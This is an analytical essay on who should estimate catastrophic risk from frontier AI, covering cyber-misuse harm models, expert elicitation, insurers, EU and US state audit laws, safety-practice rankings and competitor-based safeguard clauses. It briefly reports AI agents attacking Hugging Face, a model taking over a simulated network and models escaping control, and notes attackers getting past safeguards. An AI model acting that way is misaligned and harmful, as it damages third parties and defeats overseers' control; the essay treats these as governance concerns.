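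The brief shows that a panel can respond within weeks, but only by using evidence others have already collected. Its figures, such as 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, match those from the METR and Redwood team that spent six days at OpenAI. The panel couldn't search OpenAI's records itself. Briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

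Agreement between the two AI bodies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio helps lead both, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*, so they could easily share a mistake.

### What a panel could do

A panel might contribute most by defining common terms. It could decide how many deaths or how much damage counts as a catastrophe, which time periods to use, and what "very low" means as a yearly probability. Developers wouldn't have to adopt these definitions, but definitions from scientists in 37 countries would be harder to dismiss than a competitor's.

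A panel could also judge methods. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey would apply to a similar survey at any company. The panel could explain how much weight such surveys deserve, what a test for hidden capabilities can establish, and when a lack of incidents counts as evidence. This work would stay useful longer than an assessment of one model, and most of it wouldn't require confidential information.

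A panel could first publish its consensus findings on the risk, then each member's own estimate, anonymously and with reasons. Readers of the hypothetical panel with 30 estimates of 0.1% and ten of 5% would then see that a quarter of its members thought the risk was 50 times higher than the rest did. Governments that wanted only the consensus findings could still use those.

A panel couldn't realistically rate a company before the company released a model. METR's study of research at Anthropic took about 11 weeks, even with extensive internal data and a narrower question. The UN panel needed about three months and more than 60 online meetings to summarise published research. Its members have other jobs, some at companies that compete with those it would be rating, and it has no right to see an unreleased model. National testing institutes are better placed to do this work. The panel could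 still influence the result if an institute used the panel's definitions and advice on methods.

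## Can outsiders build numerical risk models of particular AI systems?

Even if a scientific panel settled the definitions and methods, someone would still have to do the arithmetic for each AI system. Righetti did it for bioterrorism without any developer's help. The same approach, usually called a harm model, turns what a system can do into the damage people are likely to cause with it. For cyberattacks, it multiplies four terms:

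expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

The chance of success is again the product of the chances of completing each step, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. The modeller estimates each probability twice, without AI and with it, and the difference between the two totals is the harm that AI adds. Test results are evidence of how much AI changes each probability.

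Several modest increases can multiply into a large one. If AI attracts 20% more attackers, lets each attacker make 25% more attempts and raises the chance of success by 30%, expected harm almost doubles (1.2 × 1.25 × 1.3 = 1.95).

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed public attempt, with harm models for nine kinds of attack. SaferAI, a non-profit, led the work, with co-authors from Cisco, RAND, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. None of the 20 authors lists a frontier developer as an employer. The only funding they acknowledge is an EU grant that partly supported one of them, so it isn't clear who paid for the rest of the work.

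They built the scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They then removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and favoured attacks that are already common and that AI would probably make easier. The remaining nine range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a state stealing missile designs. They measured the harm from each in dollars.

In one scenario, criminal teams of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a flaw in a public web application, steal data, encrypt the firms' files and demand a ransom. The table gives the estimates without AI. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

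| Term | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per team per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the firm's systems | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Exploring the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gathering valuable data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
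| Keeping contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copying the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 15% | 30% | 50% |

The most likely values imply 2,000 attempts a year, of which 6.4%, or about 128, get as far as encrypting the files. About 38 of those victims pay. At the $100,000 or so that these teams hope to collect on average, the ransoms come to $3.8 million a year, before counting the cost of the disruption. (Murray and colleagues don't simply multiply the most likely values. They fit a distribution to each range and draw many random combinations, which also gives them a spread for the total.)

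The scenarios fall far short of catastrophe. In the closest one, a state cuts power to about a million customers, with billions of dollars in losses. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method handles rare, extreme losses poorly and can't cover entirely new kinds of attack, which have no baseline to start from.

### Nine experts and a language model

Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI using two sets of hacking tests, Cybench (40 puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). They asked experts how each term would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

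The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. Superforecasters then facilitated a discussion of the answers, and the experts answered again. This took so much work that the experts covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario, which required about 50 sets of estimates from each of them.

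For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they gave five invented personalities with different specialties. One human expert checked its answers for implausible ones. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, sometimes more than ten times as large. Claude would also be an odd choice for an independent assessment of an Anthropic system, because Anthropic develops Claude.

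With the best AI of October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms, partly because the language model expected AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. A statistical side effect also contributed. For quantities, the study's formula for the average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

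Suppose the baseline number of attackers ranges from 0 to 50, with 10 most likely. The average is 15. If the language model's best guess is also 10 but its range is only 8 to 12, the average drops to 10. The risk then appears to fall by a third only because the range is narrower.

Murray and colleagues say their results are preliminary and "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack AI helps most. This is sensible, because some errors cancel in a comparison. If the true number of criminal teams is three times the estimate both with and without AI, the error changes the dollar totals but not the percentage increase.

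### What does a solved puzzle mean?

The hardest step is probably converting a test result into a probability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop in March 2025 in which SaferAI had already tried this on a smaller scale. SaferAI asked participants how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware for an attack on a large company if the group had an AI that could solve a particular Cybench task but nothing harder. The organisers put the chance without AI at 25%.

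The experts considered five tasks in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had 15 minutes to read about it, give an estimate, discuss it and revise it. The organisers split them into two groups, separating people from the same organisation.

For the easiest task, everyone's final answer was between 25.5% and 30%. For the hardest, the three remaining members of group A said 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two remaining members of group B both said 38%. If the rest of a harm model stayed the same, using group A's answers would make its estimate of expected harm almost twice as high as using group B's.

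Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve hard competition puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that few criminals know how to use AI well, and that competition puzzles are self-contained, whereas writing real malware involves solving many connected problems at once. Both arguments are reasonable, and testing AI on more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle which is right. Murray and colleagues recommend trials that compare how people do on realistic tasks with and without AI.

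The discussions probably widened the gap. One member of group A raised an estimate for the fourth task from 40% to 55% after talking to the others. A member of group B wrote that the discussion had made them think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. If these two had swapped groups, they might have given quite different answers. The sample is tiny, and some participants felt some pressure to raise their estimate each time because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty.

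### What only the developer can see

More experts wouldn't make up for missing data. A developer can see some of the people who try to misuse its system, what they ask for and how often they come back. Outsiders mostly learn about attacks that succeeded or that a victim chose to disclose. Even the developer can't see attackers who use a competitor's system or run a freely available model on their own computers.

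Safeguards are an even bigger gap. The December models assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues explain that they could add a term for the chance of getting past the safeguards, but left it out because determined attackers can currently get past most of them. That simplification is fair for the world as a whole, but not for a particular system. If one developer's safeguards stop half of all attackers and another's stop 99%, 50 times as many attackers can get help from the first system. The December models would still produce the same risk estimate for both systems if their test scores matched.

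Outsiders also can't test a model until they know it exists, but its developer can run the calculation before then. The best AI in the December study was about six months older than Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to take over the UK institute's simulated network.

### From a factor of three to a factor of 81

Errors in the four terms multiply too. Murray and colleagues write that their estimate of how many attacks a criminal team can manage could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If all four terms were three times too high, the result would be 81 times too high (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and a true harm of $10 million a year would be estimated at $810 million.

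That is close to the worst case, because some errors will usually offset others. If the four errors are independent and each is typically a factor of three, the product will typically be off by a factor of nine. But the errors may well be correlated, since the same experts often estimate several terms, and an expert who is too impressed by AI will tend to estimate all of them too high.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to handle such errors in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They want assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than give precise probabilities, and to write down the assumptions behind each choice. Bands a factor of ten wide suit a typical error of a factor of nine. They could show that one developer's system is a hundred times as dangerous as another's, but not that it is twice as dangerous.

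Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why this kind of modelling is harder when the AI itself is the danger. Nobody can yet split a modern AI system into parts with their own failure rates, and the system might fail in ways its designers never considered.

A simpler approach would be to ask experts directly how much damage a given system will do each year. They could allow for effects that the multiplication misses. For example, more profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses persuade firms to improve their defences, which the December models hold fixed. But if one expert says $5 million and another says $500 million, nobody can tell which of their assumptions differ. It would be worth asking for both the total and the separate terms, and investigating any large gap between the total and the product of the terms.

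### Insurers

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, whereas modellers and forecasters lose little when they are wrong. Suppose an insurer promises to pay a developer $500 million if a particular disaster happens, and the true chance is 1% a year. The insurer needs to charge $5 million a year to break even on average. If it thinks the chance is 0.1%, it might charge only $500,000 and would lose money on average. A developer could shop around for the lowest premium, much as bond issuers shop for ratings, but an insurer that won the business with a careless estimate would bear the losses. An insurer can also refuse cover unless the developer shares internal information.

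Little solid public evidence exists about what insurers charge for AI risk, and it mostly concerns ordinary liability. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from the start-up Armilla for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has allowed those insurers to exclude harm from generative AI from general liability cover. Neither the policies nor the exclusions provide a probability of catastrophe. An insurer may exclude a risk because it thinks the risk is large or because it does not know how large the risk is.

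Like a developer facing liability, an insurer has less incentive to estimate risk accurately when losses exceed what it can pay. Suppose a disaster costing $1 trillion has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $10 billion a year. An insurer with $20 billion of capital can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $200 million a year, a fiftieth of the total. It still has some reason to get the probability right, but none to work out whether the damage would be $20 billion or $1 trillion. A limit on the payout has the same effect. If the disaster would bankrupt the insurer, its managers may be willing to undercharge, since they would probably collect premiums for decades before anything went wrong.

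### Is there a checked number for a named system?

None of these models has produced a yearly harm figure for a named developer's system, so a second team has no such figure to check yet. Righetti's estimate starts from an assumed level of ability. The December study's "state of the art" combines the Cybench result of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the BountyBench result of an OpenAI coding agent, so it doesn't describe an actual product. Insurers or developers may have made such estimates privately, but outsiders can't check those.

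The December study publishes enough of its working for outsiders to find problems. Murray and colleagues chose 200 attempts per team per year after calculating 150 from staff time, 350 from past attacks and 400 from the income a team would need to stay motivated. The figure of 350 starts from three or four successful attacks a year per person, multiplied up for a team of ten. But much of the evidence, including records of the LockBit ransomware gang, counts attacks per "affiliate", which elsewhere in the study means a whole team. On that reading, the figure should be about 35. The convictions of two individual hackers give some support to the higher number, and the final choice of 200 relied more on staff time, so a correction might not change it much. Someone with access to police records could settle which reading is right.

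## Whom does the law make responsible for the estimate?

No law yet requires anyone to publish a probability of catastrophe for a particular AI system. The main laws on frontier AI require developers to assess the risk but let them describe it in words instead of numbers. The laws differ more on outside checks. The European Union expects outsiders to test many new models, Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and California and New York don't require an outside check.

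### Europe's code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act makes the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable models) responsible for assessing and reducing that risk. A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that year, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show compliance another way.

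Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They can express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and it can be purely qualitative. An estimate of "moderate" is therefore acceptable, and Anthropic's "low" probably would be too. Signatories can also give a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

The Code also requires qualified external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one the developer has already assessed. The second applies if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint any. The first exception is somewhat circular, because the developer uses its own estimate of the risk to decide whether outsiders need to test the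 model. Evaluators who do take part test the model, but they don't have to say whether the developer's conclusion is right.

The developer must give the EU AI Office its full report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public may get only a summary. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has also been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, mainly when the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or when a systemic risk needs investigating. The Office doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of a named model, so it isn't yet clear how often it will use this power or how much of the results it will publish.

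### One template in three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely tracking the other two in its definitions, thresholds and structure.

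The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in Anthropic's definition, which refers to existential threats. The Act doesn't say how likely an outcome must be to count as "material", so one developer could ignore a 1-in-10,000 chance that another reports.

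The definition also covers harm only when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A ransomware attack in which a gang directs the AI through every step seems to fall outside the definition, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion.

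Large developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of any third-party involvement when they release a new model. A developer could truthfully report that no third party was involved. For models it uses only internally, it must send summaries to Illinois's emergency management agency, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from freedom of information requests. State officials could therefore learn about a model like Anthropic's Model 2 well before the public does, but they would be relying on the developer's summary.

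### What an Illinois auditor has to check

The yearly audit sets Illinois apart. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first law in the United States to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result.

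The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains the framework and reporting duties. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess internal controls. It doesn't have to state how large the risk is, or whether the developer's evidence supports its rating.

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to survey its staff on whether a model could automate research and to have two executives approve the result. If the developer does both, an auditor can report full compliance even if the survey was too small to show anything. METR's main criticism of Anthropic's February report was that the evidence was inadequate, and that could be entirely outside the scope of such an audit.

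One clause might still require the auditor to examine the risk conclusion. The same section prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with the whole section has to consider whether the developer made any. The auditor can also read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, which would help in a case like Anthropic's August report, where Anthropic denied in the public version that AI had doubled the pace of progress but called it plausible in the private one. But the clause exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and Anthropic could make a decent argument that its denial met that standard.

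The drafting is also inconsistent. Developers will be able to comply by following equivalent federal rules if those rules require independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". This suggests that the Illinois General Assembly thought its own audit covered the assessment too. But the natural reading of the audit clause is narrower, and a cautious auditor would probably adopt it, because a finding of non-compliance is easier to defend than a disagreement about probability.

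The state might not see the auditor's full report. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If the agency or the attorney general asks for access, they too receive the report "with redactions" under the Act, and these can protect trade secrets as well as security. The developer must describe and justify what it removed and keep the unredacted copy for at least five years.

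Penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.006% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $1.5 billion for the same developer.

The protections for employees could matter more than the fines. Boeing's authorised representatives kept their warnings inside the company partly because they often had no duty to pass them on. Illinois law doesn't create such a duty either, but it lets staff responsible for catastrophic risk report a substantial danger to state or federal authorities, and it bars the developer from retaliating.

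### California decides who may call themselves an auditor

Two newer California laws regulate auditors instead of requiring audits. Under SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

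GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which states that nobody has to hire one of these organisations to develop or operate AI. The organisations can charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the result. Each must report its methods and funding sources to the agency and the legislature every year, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any developer.

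SB 813 comes closer than the Illinois audit to requiring the skill needed to estimate risk, since it defines these organisations by their ability to assess risk. But it separately defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft would have had a new state commission write "advanced safety standards" as well as minimum compliance standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text omits the commission and both sets of standards.

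A developer could still have a good reason to buy an audit. If someone sues over harm from its AI, having had an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The law refers to an audit having been performed, not to its findings, so a company worried about lawsuits could want an audit on file without caring much how demanding it was.

### Dates without a regulator

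Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers as internal controls, an internal team that makes sure they work, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The Accord is voluntary. On legislation, it says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

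The external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate properly. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the test is whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A filter designed to stop 90% of dangerous requests could pass this test by stopping 90%, even if the other 10% made a catastrophe likely.

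The companies have since agreed to some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after the companies met with officials on 3 December, the White House announced that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are standards for the controls they are auditing. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

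The companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls (Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*). If the Forum writes those standards, the companies will have chosen both the auditors and the standards for the audits. In October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that nothing released by then gave the president's new AI task force a role in enforcing the Accord.

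### The texts side by side

| Instrument | Who must assess the risk | Must an outsider check it? | Who picks and pays the outsider | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer | Under the Code, outsiders test the model, with two exceptions; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | Developer appoints and presumably pays; the AI Office can appoint experts for its own evaluations | AI Office gets the full report; the public may get a summary |
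| California SB 53 | Developer | No, but it must disclose any outside involvement | Developer, if it uses one | Public summaries; the state gets summaries on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | No | Developer, if it uses one | Public reports; incident reports to the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Yes, yearly from 2028, for compliance; the risk conclusion only indirectly | Developer picks and pays; no payment tied to results | Public and state get a redacted audit report |
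| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not assigned | No; they regulate auditors | Under SB 813, the assessed company may pay | SB 813 requires reports on auditors' methods, not on their findings |
| White House Accord | Signatory companies | Yes, but voluntary; covers whether controls work | Company hires the auditor | Board committee; no stated duty to publish |

Every text that assigns the first assessment assigns it to the developer. When a text calls for an outsider, the developer usually chooses one, and the outsider mostly checks tests, procedures or controls. None of the texts requires an outsider to estimate the risk.

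The EU is the main exception to this pattern, because a public body there can choose the examiner, set the question and demand access. Illinois is a partial exception if auditors take the clause on misleading statements seriously. The Accord fits the pattern almost perfectly, unsurprisingly, since the companies agreed to sign it.

Congress could change this. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft under which the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations. Large developers would still choose which licensed organisation to hire.

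### Why the developer might go first

The best reason to start with the developer is that it knows things nobody else does. Anthropic discovered the gap in its own bioweapons filters, and an outside evaluator estimating the risk the month before would probably have assumed the filters worked. A legal duty to assess the risk also gives the company a reason to collect the evidence.

Who estimates the risk also affects who can be held responsible for a mistake. If a regulator makes the estimate and gets it wrong, the developer can reply that it relied on the official figure. If the developer has to publish its own assessment, a court can ask what the developer knew and whether its statement was reasonable. The developer is also the only party that can immediately add a safeguard or stop a training run.

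Independent estimates also take time and skilled staff. METR spent about 11 weeks studying the pace of research at one company. If a developer released a new model every two months, an assessor working at that speed would still be studying one model when the next came out. Money is less of an obstacle. From 2027, Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act, and a state could fund independent estimates in the same way.

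### The developer's question and the developer's examiner

These are good reasons for requiring a developer to make an estimate, but they don't show that it should also decide what to estimate and who checks it. Under SB 315, the developer defines the capability thresholds that count as dangerous. It can also change them, as Anthropic did in August, provided it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. This rule prevents quiet changes, but a company can still move a threshold that it is about to cross, and the next audit would check compliance with the new threshold.

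The statute slightly narrows the developer's choice of which risks to cover. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic left cyber risks out of its core threat models. Under SB 315, a large developer's framework has to address catastrophic risk as the Act defines it, which includes autonomous cyberattacks, so the developer would find it harder to leave cyber risks out altogether.

The rules on auditors look weaker. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to favor the client. Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their own auditors, and false reports were common even though the rules limited how long an auditor could serve one factory. SB 315 doesn't set such a limit, assign auditors at random or require a second team to re-check their work. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report.

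Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed American companies. California's agency will have a mild version of the power to revoke accreditation, since it can consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to suspend a designated organisation. Suspension is only a threat if developers have some reason to prefer a designated auditor.

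A smaller change to the Illinois law would deal with its biggest omission. The law could require the auditor to report whether the developer's evidence supports its risk rating and, if not, what further evidence is needed. METR has done this for Anthropic five times, so it is possible, at least with a willing developer. The developer would still make the first estimate, but it could no longer pass the audit just by following a weak procedure correctly.

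## Whose numbers can be used to compare developers?

Suppose every developer had to publish a yearly probability of catastrophe. In an invented example, developer A's true risk is 1 in 1,000 and developer B's is 1 in 500, so B is twice as dangerous. A understates its risk by a factor of 2 and B by a factor of 5, which makes B look safer. An outside assessor understates both risks by a factor of 3, so B still looks twice as dangerous as A.

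| Who estimates | A's risk | B's risk | Which looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the truth) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | B |
| Each developer | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,500 | A |
| One assessor | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,500 | B |

The assessor's estimate for A is less accurate than A's own, but the assessor gets the comparison right. The ratio of two estimates equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their errors, so an error that multiplies both estimates by the same factor cancels out. Using the same estimator for all developers therefore matters more for comparing them than using an unbiased one. Avoiding bias still matters for deciding whether a risk of 1 in 500 is acceptable.

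When an assessor compares two developers, only the error common to both estimates cancels. For example, an assessor might have a typical error of 0.8 on the log10 scale, or a factor of about six. If developer B is twice as dangerous as developer A and the assessor's errors about them are unrelated, it will rank them correctly only about 60% of the time. If most of the error is shared (0.75, with a separate error of 0.28 for each developer), that rises to about 78%. If B were ten times as dangerous as A, these figures would be 81% and 99%.

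An assessor that evaluates both developers can still rank them wrongly, for example because it has less access to one of them. If B hides its incident records and the assessor therefore understates B's risk by a factor of 10, the estimate for B is 1 in 5,000 and B again looks safer than A. METR spent about 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic but only six days on the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, so those studies are a poor basis for comparing the two companies.

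Assessing developers on different dates can also distort the comparison. If two equally dangerous developers both double their risk every six months, an assessor who studies one in January and the other in July will find the second twice as dangerous. The developers may also pose different threats. An assessor who understands bioterrorism well but misalignment badly will probably misjudge a developer whose main danger is misalignment, even if the assessor studies both developers on the same day with equal access.

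### Scores for policies and practices

In each published comparison of developers, the same assessor rates every company but doesn't estimate risk. In December 2025, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

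SaferAI gives a company 0% on a criterion if the company's policy doesn't mention the practice and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Writing "we may consider" in a policy earns a lower score than writing "we will". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is broader. The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The experts chose their own weights. The Institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

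| Company | Policy score, SaferAI (December 2025) | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
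| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not scored | F (0.33) |

A ranking of practices could be the reverse of a ranking by risk. Suppose one company has a very powerful model, and its excellent safeguards halve the risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. Another company has no safety policy, but its model is so weak that the risk is 1 in 100,000. The first company deserves the better grade, even though its model is 100 times as risky. The Institute's overall grade also covers things like user privacy and watermarking, which have little to do with catastrophe.

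The two sets of scores differ somewhat even on practices. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study but much lower in the Institute's index. SaferAI says this is because Meta makes firmer written commitments, while other indices also count things like published safety research.

SaferAI also helped write G42's policy, which it ranked third. It disclosed its role, and the score could still be right, but G42 may have known better than other developers what the scorers wanted. Mistral and Z.ai got no score because they hadn't published the policies they had promised, while Cohere published one and came last.

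The Institute didn't have equal access to the companies in its index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered its survey and took the top five places, while the four companies that didn't answer took the bottom four. Companies with weak practices may have less to report, and answering didn't help Z.ai much, since it finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer. But answering the survey was one of the 37 indicators, so the index partly measures how willing companies are to deal with the Institute. Mistral said that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

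The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's C therefore doesn't reflect the attack.

### When developers use each other as the baseline

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks judged their added risk partly against competitors' models. The six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Judging risk this way could let a company weaken its safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

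Anthropic's policy shows how such a clause can become broader. In 2023, the policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, the company could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its own safeguards for this reason, it would press the US government to regulate.

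OpenAI set stricter conditions for such a change in April 2025. It would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's position, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor.

There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If attackers can already get everything they need from a freely available model, putting strict safeguards on a similar model burdens honest users and prevents few attacks. It may also put the careful company at a disadvantage.

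But the company has to judge its competitor's capabilities and safeguards, often with little inside information, and it benefits from concluding that the competitor is worse. Williams and colleagues point out that even if the company is right, attackers may not know about the competitor's model, may find it hard to switch, or may do more damage by using both models together. The argument is weaker still for misalignment. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%, so the first model's risk doesn't excuse the risk added by the second.

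If each developer justifies its safeguards by pointing to a less careful developer, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Suppose four developers each block 90% of attackers, and a fifth blocks only 50%. The four then lower their figure to 55%, which is still higher than the fifth's. The share of attackers who get help from each of the four models rises from 10% to 45%. This does no harm only if all the additional attackers would otherwise have used the fifth model.

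Safeguards can also erode gradually. If each change raises the total risk by 10%, five developers that each make three such changes will together multiply it by about four (1.1¹⁵ ≈ 4.2). Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, because the small increases may add up unnoticed. They also warn that pointing to competitors may not protect a company in court. Suppose a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some countries would still hold each mine liable.

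Williams and colleagues studied the clauses in force in October 2025, which may change. OpenAI has since announced that it is rewriting its framework, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports. However, the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do.

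A neutral assessor could check whether a competitor's safeguards really are weaker. If they are, other developers might use its findings to justify weakening their own. A regulator could prevent this by setting a maximum risk that applies whatever competitors do, but it would then need estimates of each developer's absolute risk, as well as comparisons.

### Four ways to produce comparable estimates

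| Arrangement | Bias | Access | Comparability | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-estimates on a common form | Different for each developer | Full | Same definitions, but different biases | Fast | Low |
| Self-estimates challenged by a regulator | Smaller, but still different | Full for the developer; depends on the law for the regulator | Moderate | Weeks to months | Moderate |
| One assessor for all, assigned and paid centrally | Partly shared, so some of it cancels | Must be equal at every developer | High for risks the assessor understands | Months | High |
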